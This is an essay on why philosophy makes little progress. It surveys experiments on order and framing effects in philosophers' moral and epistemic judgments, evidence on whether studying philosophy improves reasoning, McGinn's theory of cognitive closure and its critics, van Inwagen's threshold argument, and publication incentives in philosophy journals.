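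The best-known example from neuroscience concerns free will. In the early 1980s, Benjamin Libet asked people to move a hand whenever they liked and to note when they first felt the urge. The brain activity preceding the movement began about a third of a second before the time they reported. Some people inferred that the brain decides first and that conscious choice is an illusion. That inference assumes that the early activity is the decision itself, rather than preparation that may not lead to a movement. It also assumes that a free decision has to begin in consciousness. Many compatibilists reject the second assumption because they think an action is free if it comes from the person's own desires and reasons, regardless of when the person becomes aware of the decision.

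Chalmers thinks physics may have had more effect than neuroscience on the big questions about the mind. Physicists have found evidence that events at the smallest scale have only physical causes, which leaves little room for a non-physical mind that moves the body. This is a serious challenge to interactionist dualism, the view that there is such a mind. Some dualists reject the argument. Those who accept it can still hold that experience is non-physical but has no effect on the body, so the evidence counts against one view without establishing another.

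New evidence can also mislead philosophers. In a discussion at Daily Nous' *In Which Areas of Philosophy Should We Expect Faster Progress?*, Kenny Easwaran suggested that new data can help with old questions, as linguists' records of thousands of languages have helped philosophers of language. Another commenter replied that reading about evolution had pushed the British Idealists, philosophers of the nineteenth and early twentieth centuries, in the wrong direction on socialism. The theory of evolution was sound, so if this commenter is right, the Idealists went wrong in drawing political conclusions from it, and no experiment in biology could have exposed that mistake.

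### Partial substitutes and stricter standards

Philosophers can test their theories, but each test rules out only some of them. The least controversial test is consistency. If someone's claims contradict one another, at least one of them is false, and other people can confirm the contradiction. But many rival theories are internally consistent, and a contradiction does not show which claim to drop.

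Formal models can rule out more, because a precise theory often has consequences that its supporters did not foresee. Early in the twentieth century, some mathematicians hoped to capture all of mathematics in one formal system. Kurt Gödel proved in 1931 that any consistent system with clearly specified axioms and enough arithmetic leaves some arithmetical statement that it can neither prove nor disprove. This refuted the view that arithmetical truth is provability in a single such system. Chalmers lists this result with relativity and evolution among the partial exceptions, because other versions of formalism survive. Such results are most decisive in logic and the philosophy of mathematics, where the subject is itself formal. In ethics, a model shows what follows from its assumptions about value, and people who reject those assumptions can ignore it.

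Judgements about cases can refute a general theory, as Gettier's examples showed, but they do much less to support a positive one, since many theories fit the same judgements. Different philosophers' judgements are also less independent than they look. If a thousand philosophers learned the same judgement from the same textbook, their agreement does not amount to a thousand separate checks. Without outside feedback, philosophers may also find it hard to tell whether their judgement is improving.

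Timothy Williamson thinks that philosophers could learn much more from such tests by applying them strictly. In "Must Do Better", he writes that something must discipline philosophical work, and his candidates include semantics, logic, common sense, imaginary examples, the findings of other fields, and the elegance and simplicity of theories. A philosopher who accepts such a constraint must try systematically to conform to it, and it should be easier to tell whether she has conformed than to answer the original question. Williamson accepts that some philosophers will reject any given constraint, but he replies that even they can learn from strict work what follows from it. He also thinks that clear standards let students judge arguments for themselves instead of deferring to famous teachers.

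These standards would make philosophical work more public and easier to repeat, but they would not make it independent of the disputes it is meant to settle. For example, Williamson has argued that everything that exists exists necessarily. On this view, if your parents had never met, there would still have been something that could have been you, although it would not have been a person. The logician Greg Restall (2025), in *Must Do "Must Do Better" Better*, finds much to appreciate in Williamson's methods but traces this conclusion partly to an idiosyncratic understanding of logic and semantics. He argues that a more orthodox understanding undercuts the case for it. Both men are expert logicians who value rigour, so stricter proofs would not bring them together unless they first agreed on how to understand logic.

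Williamson says the best way to find out what philosophy can achieve as a theoretical subject is to practise it with as much discipline as possible and judge the results in the long run. He does not promise that stricter standards will produce agreement.

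## Experiments on whether philosophical training builds reliable judgment

A field without external checks on its theories could still make progress if its members had well-trained judgment. Nurses in an intensive care unit for newborns could tell which infants were developing dangerous infections before blood tests came back positive, although at first they could not explain how. Kahneman and Klein (2009) use this example in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* to ask when an expert's quick judgment deserves trust. Kahneman was a psychologist known for documenting errors of intuition, while Klein studied fire commanders and other experts who usually get things right. They expected to disagree, but they agreed on two conditions for trusting such judgment.

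First, the environment must be regular, so that the cues an expert notices reliably predict what happens next. Second, the expert must be able to learn those cues through long practice, with feedback that is "both rapid and unequivocal". Stock pickers fail the first condition, because if public information reliably predicted a share's price, the price would already reflect it. Feedback can also mislead. Kahneman and Klein mention an early twentieth-century physician who often had hunches about which patients on a ward were about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling their tongues without washing his hands, so he infected the patients he suspected and his hunches came true.

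Moral philosophy may meet the first condition. If there are truths about when killing is wrong, features such as consent may be reliable signs of them. But moral philosophy seems to fail the second condition, because a philosopher who judges that a surgeon may not kill one patient to save five never finds out whether she was right. Her students get prompt feedback, but it comes from her own judgment, so they may learn her mistakes. People may get better feedback on their judgments about ordinary concepts. Adults correct children who misuse the word "know", so most people have had plenty of practice at telling when it applies.

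Kahneman and Klein were writing about quick judgments, but philosophers also think slowly. By 2010 experimenters had found that lay people's judgments about imaginary cases depend on things that should not matter, such as the order in which the cases are presented. Many philosophers replied that trained philosophers would do better. Experimenters could test this reply, known as the "expertise defence".

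### Order and wording in moral cases

The best-known tests use the trolley problem. In the Switch case, a runaway boxcar is about to kill five people, and a bystander can divert it onto a side track, where it will kill one. In the Push case, the bystander can save the five only by pushing a heavy man into the boxcar's path.

Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012), in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, gave the Switch and Push cases in different orders to philosophers, other academics and non-academics. Among philosophers, 54 per cent rated the two acts as morally equal when Switch came first, and 73 per cent did when Push came first. The figures were 55 and 71 per cent for other academics, 53 and 68 per cent for non-academics, and 50 and 75 per cent for respondents with a philosophy doctorate and competence in ethics.

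The order of the cases mostly affected judgments about Switch, the case of diverting the boxcar. People tend to condemn pushing regardless of which case they see first, and those who have just condemned it often condemn diverting the boxcar as well. Those who first approve of diverting it seldom then approve of pushing. It is reasonable to want to treat similar cases alike, but that is not a reason to give up one of two conflicting judgments rather than the other.

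*Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection* (Schwitzgebel and Cushman, 2015) reports a second study, which gave expertise a better chance of making a difference. It compared 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy to 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects. Half of the participants had to wait 15 seconds before answering each question and were told to consider arguments on both sides and other ways of describing the case. For some participants, the man was dropped onto the track through a trapdoor instead of being pushed.

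On a scale from 1 (extremely good) to 7 (extremely bad), participants rated Switch 3.2 on average when it came first and 4.2 when it came second, a shift of 0.62 standard deviations that moved the average from mildly good to slightly bad. Participants told to reflect took about twice as long, but the order affected them just as much. In one analysis, order effects were slightly smaller among philosophers, but the difference could be due to chance. Philosophers who claimed expertise on the trolley problem, or who said their opinions were already stable, did not show smaller order effects than the rest. Professors specialising in ethics gave their two cases the same rating 26 per cent of the time when Switch came first and 56 per cent when it came second, compared with 42 and 52 per cent for other philosophers. Because there were only 99 ethics specialists, their larger shift may be due to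 chance, but it does not support the expertise defence.

The same people also chose between two responses to a disaster. In one version, a disease threatens 800 people. Some participants read that Programme A would save 200 of them, while Programme B had a one-in-four chance of saving everyone and a three-in-four chance of saving no one. Others read about the same programmes in terms of deaths. In the first such case they saw, 32 per cent of philosophers chose the gamble when the text mentioned lives saved, and 79 per cent when it mentioned deaths. For the other academics, the figures were 43 and 83 per cent. Participants were randomly assigned to a wording, so the gap suggests that the wording changed the answers of at least 47 per cent of the philosophers.

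The psychologist David Mandel has suggested that such choices may be rational, because people may take "200 will be saved" to mean "at least 200" and "600 will die" to mean "at least 600". Schwitzgebel and Cushman reply that experts on these puzzles would know the numbers are exact. They also note that, on Mandel's explanation, the effect should have been just as strong in the second case each person saw, where the wording was reversed, but choices in that case moved closer to an even split.

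The order in which philosophers see cases can also affect whether they endorse a general principle. According to the doctrine of double effect, it is worse to harm someone as a means to a good end than as a side effect of pursuing it, which would explain why pushing someone in Push is worse than diverting the trolley in Switch. *The Instability of Professional Philosophers' Endorsement* (Schwitzgebel 2012) reports that in the first study 62 per cent of philosophers endorsed the doctrine after seeing Switch first, but only 46 per cent after seeing Push first. The experimenters also varied the order of two cases about moral luck, such as a drunk driver who hits a tree and one who hits a child. Seventy per cent endorsed the doctrine when both orders favoured treating the paired cases differently, compared with 28 per cent when both favoured treating them alike.

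Schwitzgebel concluded that some philosophers choose principles to justify judgments that the order of the cases has already influenced. This conclusion is much less secure than the finding that order affects judgments about the cases themselves. In the second study, 59 per cent endorsed the principle when Switch came first and 62 per cent did in the other order, so the effect had disappeared. But the second study used a different mix of cases, and only 66 philosophers who did not know of the earlier research took a version close to the original.

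### Mixed results on other influences

*Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments* (Horvath and Wiegmann, 2021) tested a wider range of influences. It gave moral philosophers and lay people five scenarios, each with a different irrelevant feature that might sway them. In one, a man on a pier can divert a shark from five swimmers, but the shark will then kill a fisherman. Some participants read that his action would save the five, and others that it would kill the fisherman.

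Across all five scenarios, the irrelevant features affected both groups. The effect was somewhat smaller for philosophers, but the difference was not statistically significant. By a strict standard, only the choice between a certain rescue and a gamble swayed the philosophers, while both that choice and the shark wording swayed lay people. Horvath and Wiegmann count this as a genuine advantage for the philosophers. The advantage is fragile because, as Wiegmann accepted, the shark result would not survive a correction for running several tests. He would still bet on it holding up in a new experiment.

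Some reported biases may not exist. In 2013, Tobia, Buckwalter and Stich reported that philosophers judge an act differently depending on whether they imagine doing it themselves or watching someone else do it. Horvath and Wiegmann found no such effect in either philosophers or laypeople, and think there probably isn't one.

Epistemologists have done better than lay people on some questions about knowledge. When experimenters asked whether a little girl knew how a coin flip would come out, about 34 per cent of lay people agreed that she did, but only 4 per cent of epistemologists. However, epistemologists' own judgments may differ from the consensus that reference works report. In a standard example, a man drives through an area full of fake barns and happens to look at the one real barn. Reference works report broad agreement among epistemologists that he does not know it is a barn, but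 epistemologists who judged cases with the same structure tended to say that the person does know.

Personality is a different kind of influence because it is stable over time. Schulz, Cokely and Feltz (2011), in *Persistent bias in expert judgments about free will and moral responsibility*, tested people's knowledge of the free will debate and found that even among the experts, extraverts were more likely to give compatibilist answers. A difference in such a trait could in principle keep two philosophers from agreeing, however long they argued.

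The influence looks small, however. Feltz and Cokely's *Extraversion and compatibilist intuitions*, which combines the results of many studies, reports an average correlation of about 0.19, so extraversion accounts for less than 4 per cent of the variation in judgments. The link was strongest for vivid cases such as murder. For the abstract question philosophers argue about, whether free will is compatible with determinism, the correlation was 0.09, and the true value might be zero. A survey that Daily Nous describes in *What Predicts Professional Philosophers' Views?* found no link between specific philosophical views and any of the five main personality traits, including extraversion. The survey used a strict statistical standard, so it could have missed a weak link, but it should have detected a strong one.

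### What studying philosophy improves

Philosophers do well on tests of general reasoning. One test question is how long 100 machines need to make 100 widgets if 5 machines make 5 widgets in 5 minutes. Many people answer 100 minutes, but the right answer is 5. Schwitzgebel and Cushman cite a 2010 study in which philosophers did unusually well on such questions, and a 1991 study in which philosophy graduate students were much better than schoolteachers and others at evaluating arguments and evidence.

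These differences may exist before anyone studies philosophy. Prinzing and Vazquez's *Does Studying Philosophy Make People Better Thinkers?* reports that students in the first week of an introductory course already scored higher than the general population on logic and reflection. It also describes an analysis of 52 earlier studies, which did not show that philosophy courses improve critical thinking more than other courses. One technique, drawing diagrams of how the claims in an argument support one another, produced substantial gains.

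In *Studying Philosophy Does Make People Better Thinkers*, Prinzing and Vazquez (2025) addressed the problem of selection with records of 649,511 American students, including 4,843 philosophy majors. The students had answered surveys at the start and end of college. Students who later majored in philosophy did start out ahead. A student who scored one standard deviation above average on the verbal part of the SAT, a college entrance test, had 57 per cent greater odds of choosing the subject.

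They then compared students with similar starting scores. For the GRE and LSAT, the graduate and law school entrance tests that students take near the end of college, they adjusted for SAT results. For students' reports of their own intellectual habits, they adjusted for answers to the same questions four years earlier. The table gives philosophy majors' lead over all other students, in standard deviations, and philosophy's rank among majors with at least 200 students.

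| Measure | Philosophy majors' lead | Rank |
|---|---|---|
| GRE verbal reasoning | 0.48 | 1st of 57 |
| LSAT | 0.35 | 1st of 57 |
| GRE quantitative reasoning | No significant difference | 30th of 57 |
| Habits of mind, such as curiosity and rigour | 0.24 | 1st of 62 |
| Openness to other views | 0.21 | 6th of 62 |

In raw scores, this is 33 points on the verbal GRE, which then had a maximum of 800, and about 2 points on the LSAT, which has a maximum of 180. Prinzing and Vazquez got similar results from a second analysis. They estimated each student's probability of majoring in philosophy from test scores, family background, religion, politics and other facts, and used these estimates to weight the comparison. They also checked whether only the strongest philosophy students take the later tests, and found no sign that this happens.

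This is good evidence, but weaker than an experiment that randomly assigned students to majors. The SAT has no section devoted to logic, so philosophy majors may have begun with an advantage in logic that the adjustment missed. They were also about three and a half times as likely as others to take the LSAT, and if many of them had planned on law school from the start, they may have practised harder for the test. Philosophy majors showed no gain in quantitative reasoning, which counts somewhat against the idea that philosophy simply attracts students who improve at everything.

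### Checking arguments and reaching answers

Philosophers could be good at one part of their work and not at another. Kahneman and Klein call this "fractionated expertise" and think it is the norm in most professions. Auditors, for example, may be skilled at checking accounts receivable but much less so at detecting fraud.

When a philosophy student draws a bad inference, her teacher can quickly show her the mistake by describing a situation in which her premises are true and her conclusion is false. Referees and critics later do the same for her published work. This is close to the prompt, clear feedback that Kahneman and Klein require, and the LSAT also tests the ability to spot bad inferences. Nobody can show her in this way that she has reached the wrong answer about free will. Philosophers may therefore become very good at finding faults in arguments without becoming any more accurate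 about the final answers. This distinction also matters in training AI models.

The framing experiments fit this account fairly well. Someone who has read only one description of the disaster has made no faulty inference, so skill in logic does little to protect her from the framing. Once she reads the second description, she can notice the parallel and stick to her first answer, which may be why choices in the second case moved towards an even split. But philosophers did not do this noticeably more than other academics. Nobody has tested the distinction directly by measuring both skills in the same people before and after they study philosophy.

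### From unstable judgments to lasting disagreement

None of these experiments shows that unstable judgments cause disagreement on the big questions. If a philosopher's verdict depends on the order of two cases, at least one of the verdicts she might have given is wrong, assuming there is a right answer. But an influence that varies from one occasion to the next should make individuals waver rather than divide them into camps that defend the same positions for decades. Schwitzgebel and Cushman themselves doubt that reversing the cases would change the mind of someone like Judith Jarvis Thomson, who wrote some of the classic papers on the trolley problem. They also took a preliminary look at published papers on the problem and saw no strong relation between the order in which authors presented the cases and their conclusions.

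Meeting cases in the same order could even lead a whole profession to share a judgment. Many moral philosophers think it permissible to divert the trolley onto a side track that loops back towards the five, even though it will stop only because it hits one person on that track. In a comment on Schwitzgebel's post, the philosopher Mike Otsuka suggests that they may think so because Thomson introduced this case alongside the ordinary Switch case. When he showed undergraduates a case like Push first and then a variant with a loop, most of those who gave an opinion said that diverting the trolley was wrong.

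Lasting differences between people are a more plausible cause of lasting disagreement. Feltz and Cokely (2013), in *Predicting philosophical disagreement*, argue that philosophers should take such differences into account. But the weak results for personality limit how much personality can explain. Nick Byrd has found that philosophers who make certain reasoning errors also tend towards certain views. The errors might lead to the views, or something else, such as how a person was taught, might lead to both.

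## Whether human minds are too limited for philosophy

Philosophers might disagree because their personalities or training differ, or because the big questions have answers that no human mind can reach. This limit is called cognitive closure. A dog is cognitively closed to the properties of electrons, because no amount of time or training would let it understand them, and people may be in the same position with consciousness or free will.

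### Problems and mysteries

The linguist Noam Chomsky distinguished problems, which are questions that a given kind of creature can in principle answer, from mysteries, which are questions it cannot. He thought that the same features of a mind produce both its talents and its limits. For example, he argued that children learn their first language quickly, from limited exposure to speech, because they are born with a language faculty that leads them to expect a certain kind of grammar. Those expectations would hinder them in learning a language with a completely different kind of grammar.

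McGinn (1993), in *Problems in Philosophy*, quotes Chomsky's argument that because humans are part of the natural world and can solve certain problems, there must be others they cannot solve. Even if this is right, it does not follow that philosophical questions are among the unsolvable ones, but McGinn argues that many are. He calls his theory transcendental naturalism. It is naturalist because he thinks there is nothing supernatural about consciousness or free will, and transcendental because he thinks the answers, though ordinary facts about nature, lie beyond what humans can understand. Creatures with different minds might find these questions as easy as elementary geometry.

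He illustrates this with imaginary creatures who cannot conceive of gaps inside an object. They know that objects can be cut and squeezed, and they wonder how this is possible. Suppose the only correct explanation is that objects consist of small parts with empty space between them. Then the creatures can never find the answer. Cutting and squeezing will seem deeply puzzling to them, and some may suspect a miracle, though to us the explanation is simple science.

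McGinn applies the theory to consciousness, the self, meaning, free will and knowledge. He excludes ethics and politics, where he thinks people can argue about a question even though no scientific theory would be a suitable answer to it. This is a serious gap in explaining disagreement across philosophy, because normative ethics was among the most divided subjects in the PhilPapers surveys. He leans towards the view that human minds will never answer philosophical questions, though he allows for a weaker view, on which they are badly suited to such questions but might answer some with great effort.

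Thomas Nagel had defended a similar idea in *The View from Nowhere* (1986). He imagined people whose minds never develop beyond those of nine-year-olds. If everyone were like that, nobody could understand Gödel's theorem, but it would still be true. Our own minds may be similarly limited compared with other possible minds, so there may be facts that we cannot even conceive of. But Vlerick and Boudry's *Psychological Closure Does Not Entail Cognitive Closure* (2017) points out that McGinn, unlike Nagel, is convinced that the mind–body problem has a purely scientific solution.

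### Understanding things by combining parts

McGinn also suggests which feature of human thought might cause the trouble. He thinks people understand something best when they can pick out its basic parts, state the rules by which the parts combine, and see how the parts and rules produce what they want to explain. He calls this style of explanation CALM, for "combinatorial atomism with lawlike mappings". For example, a chemist can explain why water flows by describing how its molecules move past one another. A linguist can list words and the rules for combining them to explain how people produce sentences that nobody has said before. McGinn suspects that this way of thinking grew out of our awareness of objects in space.

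The conjecture is that CALM explanations fail for the subjects that puzzle philosophers:

- Consciousness: brain cells can combine into larger systems that do more complicated things, but a pain does not seem to be a collection of firing cells in the way that a liquid is a collection of molecules.
- The self: a person does not seem to be an assembly of bodily and mental features.
- Meaning: what a word means seems to be more than a combination of the facts that give it its meaning.
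- Free will: a free choice does not seem to be merely the sum of earlier influences, as a boat's course is the sum of wind and current.
- Knowledge: what people know about the world goes beyond their evidence and is not just a rearrangement of it.

McGinn says that in each case nature appears to be making something out of too little. He thinks this appearance comes from our way of explaining things and is not evidence of how nature works.

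McGinn says both what is distinctive about philosophical questions and why human minds are a bad match for them, as Chalmers asked when he compared an adequate explanation to a lock and a key. But McGinn admits that his conjecture is highly speculative, and two of his own examples from physics count against using it to explain disagreement. He suggests that Newton found gravity unacceptably mysterious because it could not be understood as a rearrangement of parts, and that quantum physics is puzzling for a similar reason. Yet physicists came to agree on Newton's law and the equations of quantum mechanics because they could test them. They still disagree about how to interpret quantum mechanics, because they have almost no way to test the interpretations.

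Conversely, the question of how life began is presumably about how molecules combined, so it should suit human minds well. But in *Why Isn't There More Progress in Philosophy?*, Chalmers gives it as an example of a big scientific question without much convergence. These are only a few cases, but they suggest that agreement depends more on whether people can test an answer than on whether the answer has the CALM form.

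### The recurring failed answers

McGinn believes that philosophers keep moving between the same four kinds of answer, which he abbreviates as DIME. The table shows how he applies them to consciousness.

| Kind of answer | Claim about consciousness | McGinn's complaint |
|---|---|---|
| Domesticate | It is nothing more than a physical state or a state with a certain causal role | This leaves out the experience itself |
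| Irreducible | It is a basic fact that has no explanation | This does not tell us why it depends on brains and not, say, on kidneys |
| Magical | It comes from a soul or some other supernatural source | It is doubtful that this means anything |
| Eliminate | It does not exist | This denies something obvious |

He thinks this pattern is a symptom of closure. If people cannot grasp the correct theory, they will try to make do with concepts that do not fit. When that fails, some will say there is no explanation, some will turn to the supernatural, and others will deny that there was anything to explain. He thinks all of them mistake a limit of the human mind for a fact about the world.

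The debate about free will shows how such a pattern can arise. In *The Powers of Rational Beings*, van Inwagen (2009) starts from a principle that is hard to deny. If nobody can do anything about one fact, or about its leading to a second, then nobody can do anything about the second. If determinism is true, the distant past and the laws of nature together fix everything that people do today. Nobody can do anything about the distant past, or about its leading to what people do today, so by the principle nobody can do anything about what they do today. Compatibilists therefore have to reject the principle.

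Giving up determinism creates a different problem. Suppose Jane freely decides to speak, and nothing determined that she would. Van Inwagen imagines God making a thousand exact copies of her as she was just before the decision. Some would speak and others would stay silent, and nothing would explain the difference. It is hard to see how the decision could then be up to Jane. Denying free will would avoid both problems, but van Inwagen argues that nobody can try to decide between two actions without believing that both are possible. He concludes that every position involves a mystery and chooses the one that seems smallest to him, which is that undetermined decisions are somehow up to us.

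Pérez (2005), in *Mysteries and Scandals*, objects that the failure of every answer so far would not prove that no answer is within reach. She adds that transcendental naturalism is itself a philosophical answer to the mind–body problem, so it should be counted among the others. McGinn could reply that his theory, unlike the others, explains why the rest keep failing. But that assumes they do fail, which he says he will not try to establish. More than half of the philosophers in the 2009 survey favoured physicalism about the mind. Those who think physicalism already explains consciousness will see no failure for closure to explain.

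### Van Inwagen's threshold argument

Van Inwagen (1993) has a more general argument for pessimism, which does not depend on how human reason works. In *Metaphysics*, he asks readers to pretend that IQ tests measure the abilities that metaphysics requires. A species with an average IQ of 60 clearly could not solve metaphysical problems, and one with an average of 160 would have a better chance than ours. He asks why the minimum average needed should be 90 or 95, just under our own, when it could equally well be 130, 170 or 250.

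Chalmers puts the argument in terms of probability. Humans could be well above the level of ability that philosophy requires, only just at it, or below it. If they were well above it, they would probably have made more progress by now. It would be a coincidence if they were only just at it. So they are probably below it.

For example, suppose that before looking at the record, someone gives a probability of 0.45 to humans being well above the level, 0.1 to their being just at it, and 0.45 to their being below it. If the lack of progress rules out the first possibility, the probabilities of the other two keep the same ratio but must now add up to 1. The probability that humans are below the level therefore rises to 0.45/0.55, or about 0.82.

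Chalmers denies that it would be much of a coincidence if humans were just at the level for philosophy. Humans are only just able to do a vast range of difficult mathematics and science, so they may have crossed a special threshold, beyond which a very wide range of questions gradually comes within reach. If someone assigns a probability of 0.3 to the possibility that humans are just at the level for philosophy and 0.35 to each of the other possibilities, the same calculation gives a probability of only 0.35/0.65, or about 0.54, that they are below it. Chalmers thinks it is unclear whether philosophical questions lie within the range humans can reach.

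Such a threshold might plausibly exist because people who can write down their results, correct one another and teach their students can eventually solve problems that none of them could solve alone. Mathematicians today know far more than Euclid did, although human brains have presumably changed very little since his time. But this process works best when people can recognise mistakes and successes, so philosophers may benefit less from it.

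In a later edition of his book, van Inwagen points out that Descartes invented analytical geometry and Leibniz the infinitesimal calculus, but that their philosophy was as controversial as anyone else's (reproduced in Soyo_Kim 2025, *Van Inwagen (2008). Metaphysics (1) Introduction*). This complicates the comparison with IQ, because if philosophy simply required more intelligence, we would expect the most intelligent people to get further than the rest. Either philosophy requires far more intelligence than even the most gifted humans have, or philosophers lack something other than the kind of intelligence that mathematics needs. The second possibility is closer to McGinn's view that creatures could be better than us at philosophy and worse at physics.

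### What evolution selected for

Many people are unsurprised that humans are bad at philosophy, since being good at it would not have helped their ancestors survive. In McGinn's version of this argument, reason evolved because it made behaviour flexible. A fly keeps hitting a window pane, while a person can learn that there is glass in the way and change course. But the ability to revise beliefs does not guarantee the ability to form the right beliefs about every subject.

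Chalmers points out that early humans had no use for abstract mathematics or theoretical physics either, yet people can now do both. The usual explanation is that these abilities are by-products of others that were useful. McGinn accepts this for physics but doubts that it works for philosophy. Physicists could begin with the everyday understanding of objects in space and gradually refine it. He sees no similar path from our everyday understanding of minds to a theory of how brains produce consciousness.

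The difference this reply draws between physics and philosophy is not very secure. Mathematicians now reason about spaces with infinitely many dimensions, which are far from anything our ancestors saw. Nobody could have predicted this from our ancestors' everyday spatial awareness, so it is hard to say in advance how far our everyday understanding of minds could lead.

In *Cognitive Closure Generalized*, McGinn later presented closure as a biological law that every organism can know some things and not others. His examples include the limits of human attention, memory and eyesight, and our inability to follow very long sentences. He now doubts Chomsky's idea that talents bring limits with them, since being good at one thing need not make anyone bad at another. He prefers the explanation that mental abilities use energy, so animals do not evolve abilities they do not need. He still allows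 that unneeded abilities can arise as by-products, and says each case must be considered separately. We therefore cannot tell from the law whether philosophy is one of the things that humans cannot do. The law also covers limits that people have learned to get round, for instance by writing down what they would otherwise forget.

### Critics of cognitive closure

McGinn supports his view with the idea that the mind, like a Swiss army knife, consists largely of modules specialised for particular tasks. One module gives us our everyday concepts of the mind, such as belief and choice. To explain what these concepts refer to, we have to use another module, reason, which may be no more suited to the task than the kidneys are to pumping blood.

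Pérez argues that a modular mind does not justify this pessimism. McGinn also believes in modules for language and for the everyday understanding of physical objects, but linguists and physicists have developed new concepts and built successful theories. McGinn needs to show why people cannot do the same for the mind. Pérez also finds little support for his picture of reason in two leading theories of modules. Jerry Fodor confines modules mainly to perception and language, and leaves scientific thinking to a general system that can draw on anything a person knows. Steven Pinker believes in many more modules but does not think humans have one for science. Pinker shares McGinn's pessimism about philosophy, but Pérez does not think it follows from Pinker's theory of the mind.

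The asymmetry is the strongest part of her criticism. McGinn tries to explain it by claiming that physics grew out of spatial awareness, but he offers little evidence. But he does not need modules to defend closure. He points out that a mind with a single, general-purpose way of learning could also have limits, for example because some answers are too complex for it. So Pérez has removed one reason for believing in closure but has not shown that it is false.

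Vlerick and Boudry argue that McGinn confuses two kinds of limit. Representational closure means being unable to produce a true theory of something, while psychological closure means being unable to grasp the true theory intuitively. McGinn needs to show the first, but most of what he describes, such as the feeling that the head spins, is evidence of the second. People can have a true theory that they do not find intuitive. Physicists can use quantum mechanics to predict how particles will behave, even if nobody can picture a particle in two places at once. Mathematicians likewise accepted Alpöge's computer-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026, before anyone understood the whole of it.

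Feeling that we understand a theory doesn't guarantee that it is true either. People understood Ptolemy's astronomy for centuries, although it was wrong. Vlerick and Boudry add that intuition may mislead us about the questions themselves. Asking how matter gives rise to mind could be like asking how an eternal soul enters a mortal body, a question that describes nothing real. They accept that none of this proves humans can answer the questions on McGinn's list, but they argue that he has not shown that future scientists cannot.

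McGinn could reasonably reply that when philosophers ask how consciousness can arise from the brain, they usually want to understand how it is possible. Suppose scientists had a formula that correctly predicted which brain states are conscious, but nobody could see why it held. A dualist and a physicalist could both accept the formula and still disagree about what consciousness is. Physicists are in roughly this position with quantum mechanics, since they accept the same formulas but disagree about what those formulas describe.

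The comparison with physics also depends on whether theories can be tested. Physicists can trust a theory they find bizarre because experiments support it, but philosophers often have to judge a theory by whether it makes sense to them. If the true theory of consciousness never made sense to anyone, philosophers might write it down and reject it. Vlerick and Boudry would then be right that humans could state the answer, but this would not help philosophers converge on it.

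### Telling a closed question from a hard one

McGinn accepts that no single experiment could establish or refute his theory. He asks us to imagine philosophy in a million years, with the sciences complete and philosophers still defending the same positions in about the same proportions. It would then seem reasonable to conclude that human minds are not suited to these questions. He predicts this will happen, and infers that we should accept the conclusion now.

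The inference is weak because the prediction is in dispute. Even a very long stalemate can end, as the problem of squaring the circle showed. A million years of stalemate would be much better evidence for closure, but we would expect the same stalemate if the questions had no true answers, or if humans could think of the right answers but had no way to test them.

Stronger evidence would resemble the proof that the circle cannot be squared. Mathematicians could prove this because they knew exactly what one can do with a ruler and compasses. McGinn says that his theory ideally needs a comparable account of human reason, from which one could work out what people cannot understand, and admits that he has nothing close to this. Listing the limits of one person's attention or memory would not be enough either, because communities can often do what individuals cannot.

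Successfully answering a philosophical question would show that our minds had been capable of it all along. But philosophers would have to recognise the answer as successful, and McGinn could dismiss any new theory of consciousness as one more attempt to reduce consciousness to something familiar. He suggests that we might be fully convinced that our minds are at fault only if we met creatures who found philosophy easy, although we would not understand their explanations. This leaves open whether an artificial mind could be such a creature.

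Chalmers has argued that someone who knew all the fundamental facts about the natural world and could reason perfectly would be able to work out every other truth, including the philosophical ones. If so, many of the hardest questions are hard because human reasoning is imperfect. People may or may not be able to improve enough to answer them. Chalmers recommends assuming that they can and continuing to try, since new methods or concepts may still help. McGinn also advises continuing, because his theory might be false and it would be a pity to give up if there is any chance of success.

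### Whether closure explains disagreement

Closure directly explains why people do not know the answer, but not why they disagree, because people who share an inability might all admit that they do not know. Mathematicians may have a hunch about an unproved conjecture, but they usually agree that the question is open. Philosophers mostly do not react this way. In the 2009 survey, about 84 per cent took a side on whether the mind is physical.

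McGinn's account of the four kinds of answer helps fill this gap, because people who find one kind unsatisfying may settle on another. Van Inwagen's treatment of free will adds a reason why they settle on different ones, namely that they disagree about which mystery is the smallest. *The Crazyist Metaphysics of Mind* (Schwitzgebel 2012) defends a related view without relying on closure. It argues that the central truths about the mind must include something "crazy", meaning something that conflicts with common sense and that we have no compelling reason to believe. If every option includes something hard to believe, people can reasonably differ over which to accept.

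In all these accounts, people disagree because they weigh each theory's drawbacks differently and have no way to test who is right. That could happen just as easily with a question humans can answer. People who were unable to answer a question could also agree, if they all found the same wrong theory attractive.

McGinn's theory allows for agreement on some of the survey questions. He thinks humans will never know how the brain produces consciousness, but he is confident that it does so naturally and without a soul. If he can reach that conclusion without the full explanation, other philosophers could converge on it too. A dualist will answer that there is little reason to be so confident without the explanation.

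## Professional incentives and the organisation of research

Philosophers may also disagree because of how their profession rewards them. According to this hypothesis, they build careers by publishing new positions and objections, and gain little by confirming that a colleague was right. This would lead them to put more effort into disagreeing. They would also seldom have a reason to publish their agreement, so the literature would look more divided than the profession is.

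The 2009 PhilPapers survey gives some support to the last point. Philosophers underestimated how much they agreed, as one would expect if they formed their impressions from a literature that leaves out agreement. But their own answers were also divided, even though nobody's career depended on them, so unrecorded agreement can explain only part of the problem.

### Publication

Leading philosophy journals reject nearly everything they receive. Daily Nous' *Philosophy's Journal Problem Captured in One Number?* (2025) reports that the *Journal of Philosophy* received 403 papers in the first half of 2025. By 1 July the editors had rejected 192 without sending them to referees and 63 with comments, asked for revisions to nine, and accepted one. Another 108 were awaiting a decision, and the remaining 30 had been withdrawn or had failed an initial check.

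The single acceptance makes the journal look more selective than it is, because few papers get through refereeing in six months. In the discussion below the post, Brian Weatherson noted that the journal seemed to have accepted about 90 per cent of revised papers the year before. At that rate it would eventually accept about nine of the 295 papers no longer awaiting a decision, or 3 per cent. Another commenter, David Wallace, pointed out that *Ethics* had accepted ten of the 510 papers it received in 2022. The acceptance rate is much higher, at 21.55 per cent, on the APA's *Journal of Philosophy* page, where authors record what happened to their submissions, probably because people with good news are keener to report it.

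The sociologists Harriet Zuckerman and Robert Merton compared 83 journals around 1970. According to Schultz (2010), journals in the humanities and social sciences rejected more than 70 per cent of papers, while those in the physical sciences rejected about 30 per cent. Zuckerman and Merton thought the difference probably reflected how much researchers in each field agree on standards of scholarship. If so, high rejection rates result from disagreement, though they may also add to it.

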